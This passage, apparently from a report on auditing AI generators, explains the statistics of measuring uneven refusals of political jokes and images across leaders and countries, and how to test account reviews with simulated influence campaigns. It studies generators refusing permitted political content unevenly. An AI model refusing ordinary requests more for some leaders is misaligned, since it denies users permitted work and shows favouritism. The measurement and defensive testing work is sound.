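A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either way, so it runs from about 4 to 26 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the true gap could be small enough to matter little or large enough to be a serious problem. Testing four times as many jokes would halve the interval's width.

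Matched jokes can give a more precise answer because the testers can see which jokes the generator refused for only one leader. Suppose it refused 12 jokes for both leaders, 18 only for A and 3 only for B. The totals are still 30 and 15, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 7 to 23. The 12 jokes refused for both may simply be crude, and they no longer add uncertainty to the comparison.

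Repeating a joke doesn't help in the same way. If the 100 requests about each leader were really 20 jokes, each sent five times, and the generator gave the same answer each time a joke was repeated, the testers would have 100 results but would have learned about only 20 jokes, 6 refused for A and 3 for B. The interval would then run from about −10 to 40, so the generator might actually refuse more jokes about leader B. Sending the toddler joke another thousand times would show more about how the generator treats that joke, but not how it treats the vulture joke.

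How much testers learn from rewording a joke varies by generator. In the study by Greene and colleagues, when Stability AI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version 96% of the time, compared with only 25% for OpenAI. Rewordings are therefore useful for finding out how erratic a generator is. Testers should calculate the share of refusals for each joke before comparing jokes.

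The same caution applies to DALL·E 3's 72% refusal rate for China. Urman and colleagues tried to make five images from each request, but they used only 20 political scenes per place. Even if we count just the 20 scenes, the gap between China and the English-speaking countries is too large to be due to chance.

Comparing many leaders can also produce misleading gaps by chance. Twenty leaders make 190 pairs, and even if the generator treated them all alike, we would expect nine or ten pairs to show a "significant" gap at the 95% level. The testers should choose a few comparisons in advance, or check any surprising gap with new jokes before accusing a company of favouritism.

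### Testing the account reviews

The company needs simulated campaigns to test whether it catches a network that orders ordinary cartoons for fake citizens to post, because tests of single requests can't show this. Testers would run a group of accounts as an influence operation might, with invented personas and a political aim, and post the results only on a closed copy of a social network. Incerti and colleagues built something similar to study Chinese propaganda.

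Testers can base simulations on real cases. Ahmed describes one that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-size news outlets. Any one article could have looked like routine work. A simulation could follow the same plan with seven imaginary cartoonists.

The test also needs innocent accounts that look suspicious: a marketing agency that orders in bulk, exiles who write in Persian and use a VPN, a union whose members share slogans, and an academic who studies protests. The company's reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test. The main results would be the share of campaigns the reviewers found, the number of pictures each campaign got before they found it, and the share of innocent accounts they closed.

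Measuring that last figure requires a large sample, because ordinary users vastly outnumber state-linked ones, as the base-rate calculation showed. If reviewers close none of 300 innocent accounts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would have to review about 3,000 innocent accounts and close none. Outside reviewers could also re-examine a random sample of real closures, but this would intrude further on users' privacy.

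Simulated campaigns are limited by what their designers can think of, and most of the known cases involve operators who were careless enough to get caught. The test should therefore include some campaigns that the company expects to miss. Otherwise the score will mostly measure how well reviewers recognise campaigns like those already caught.
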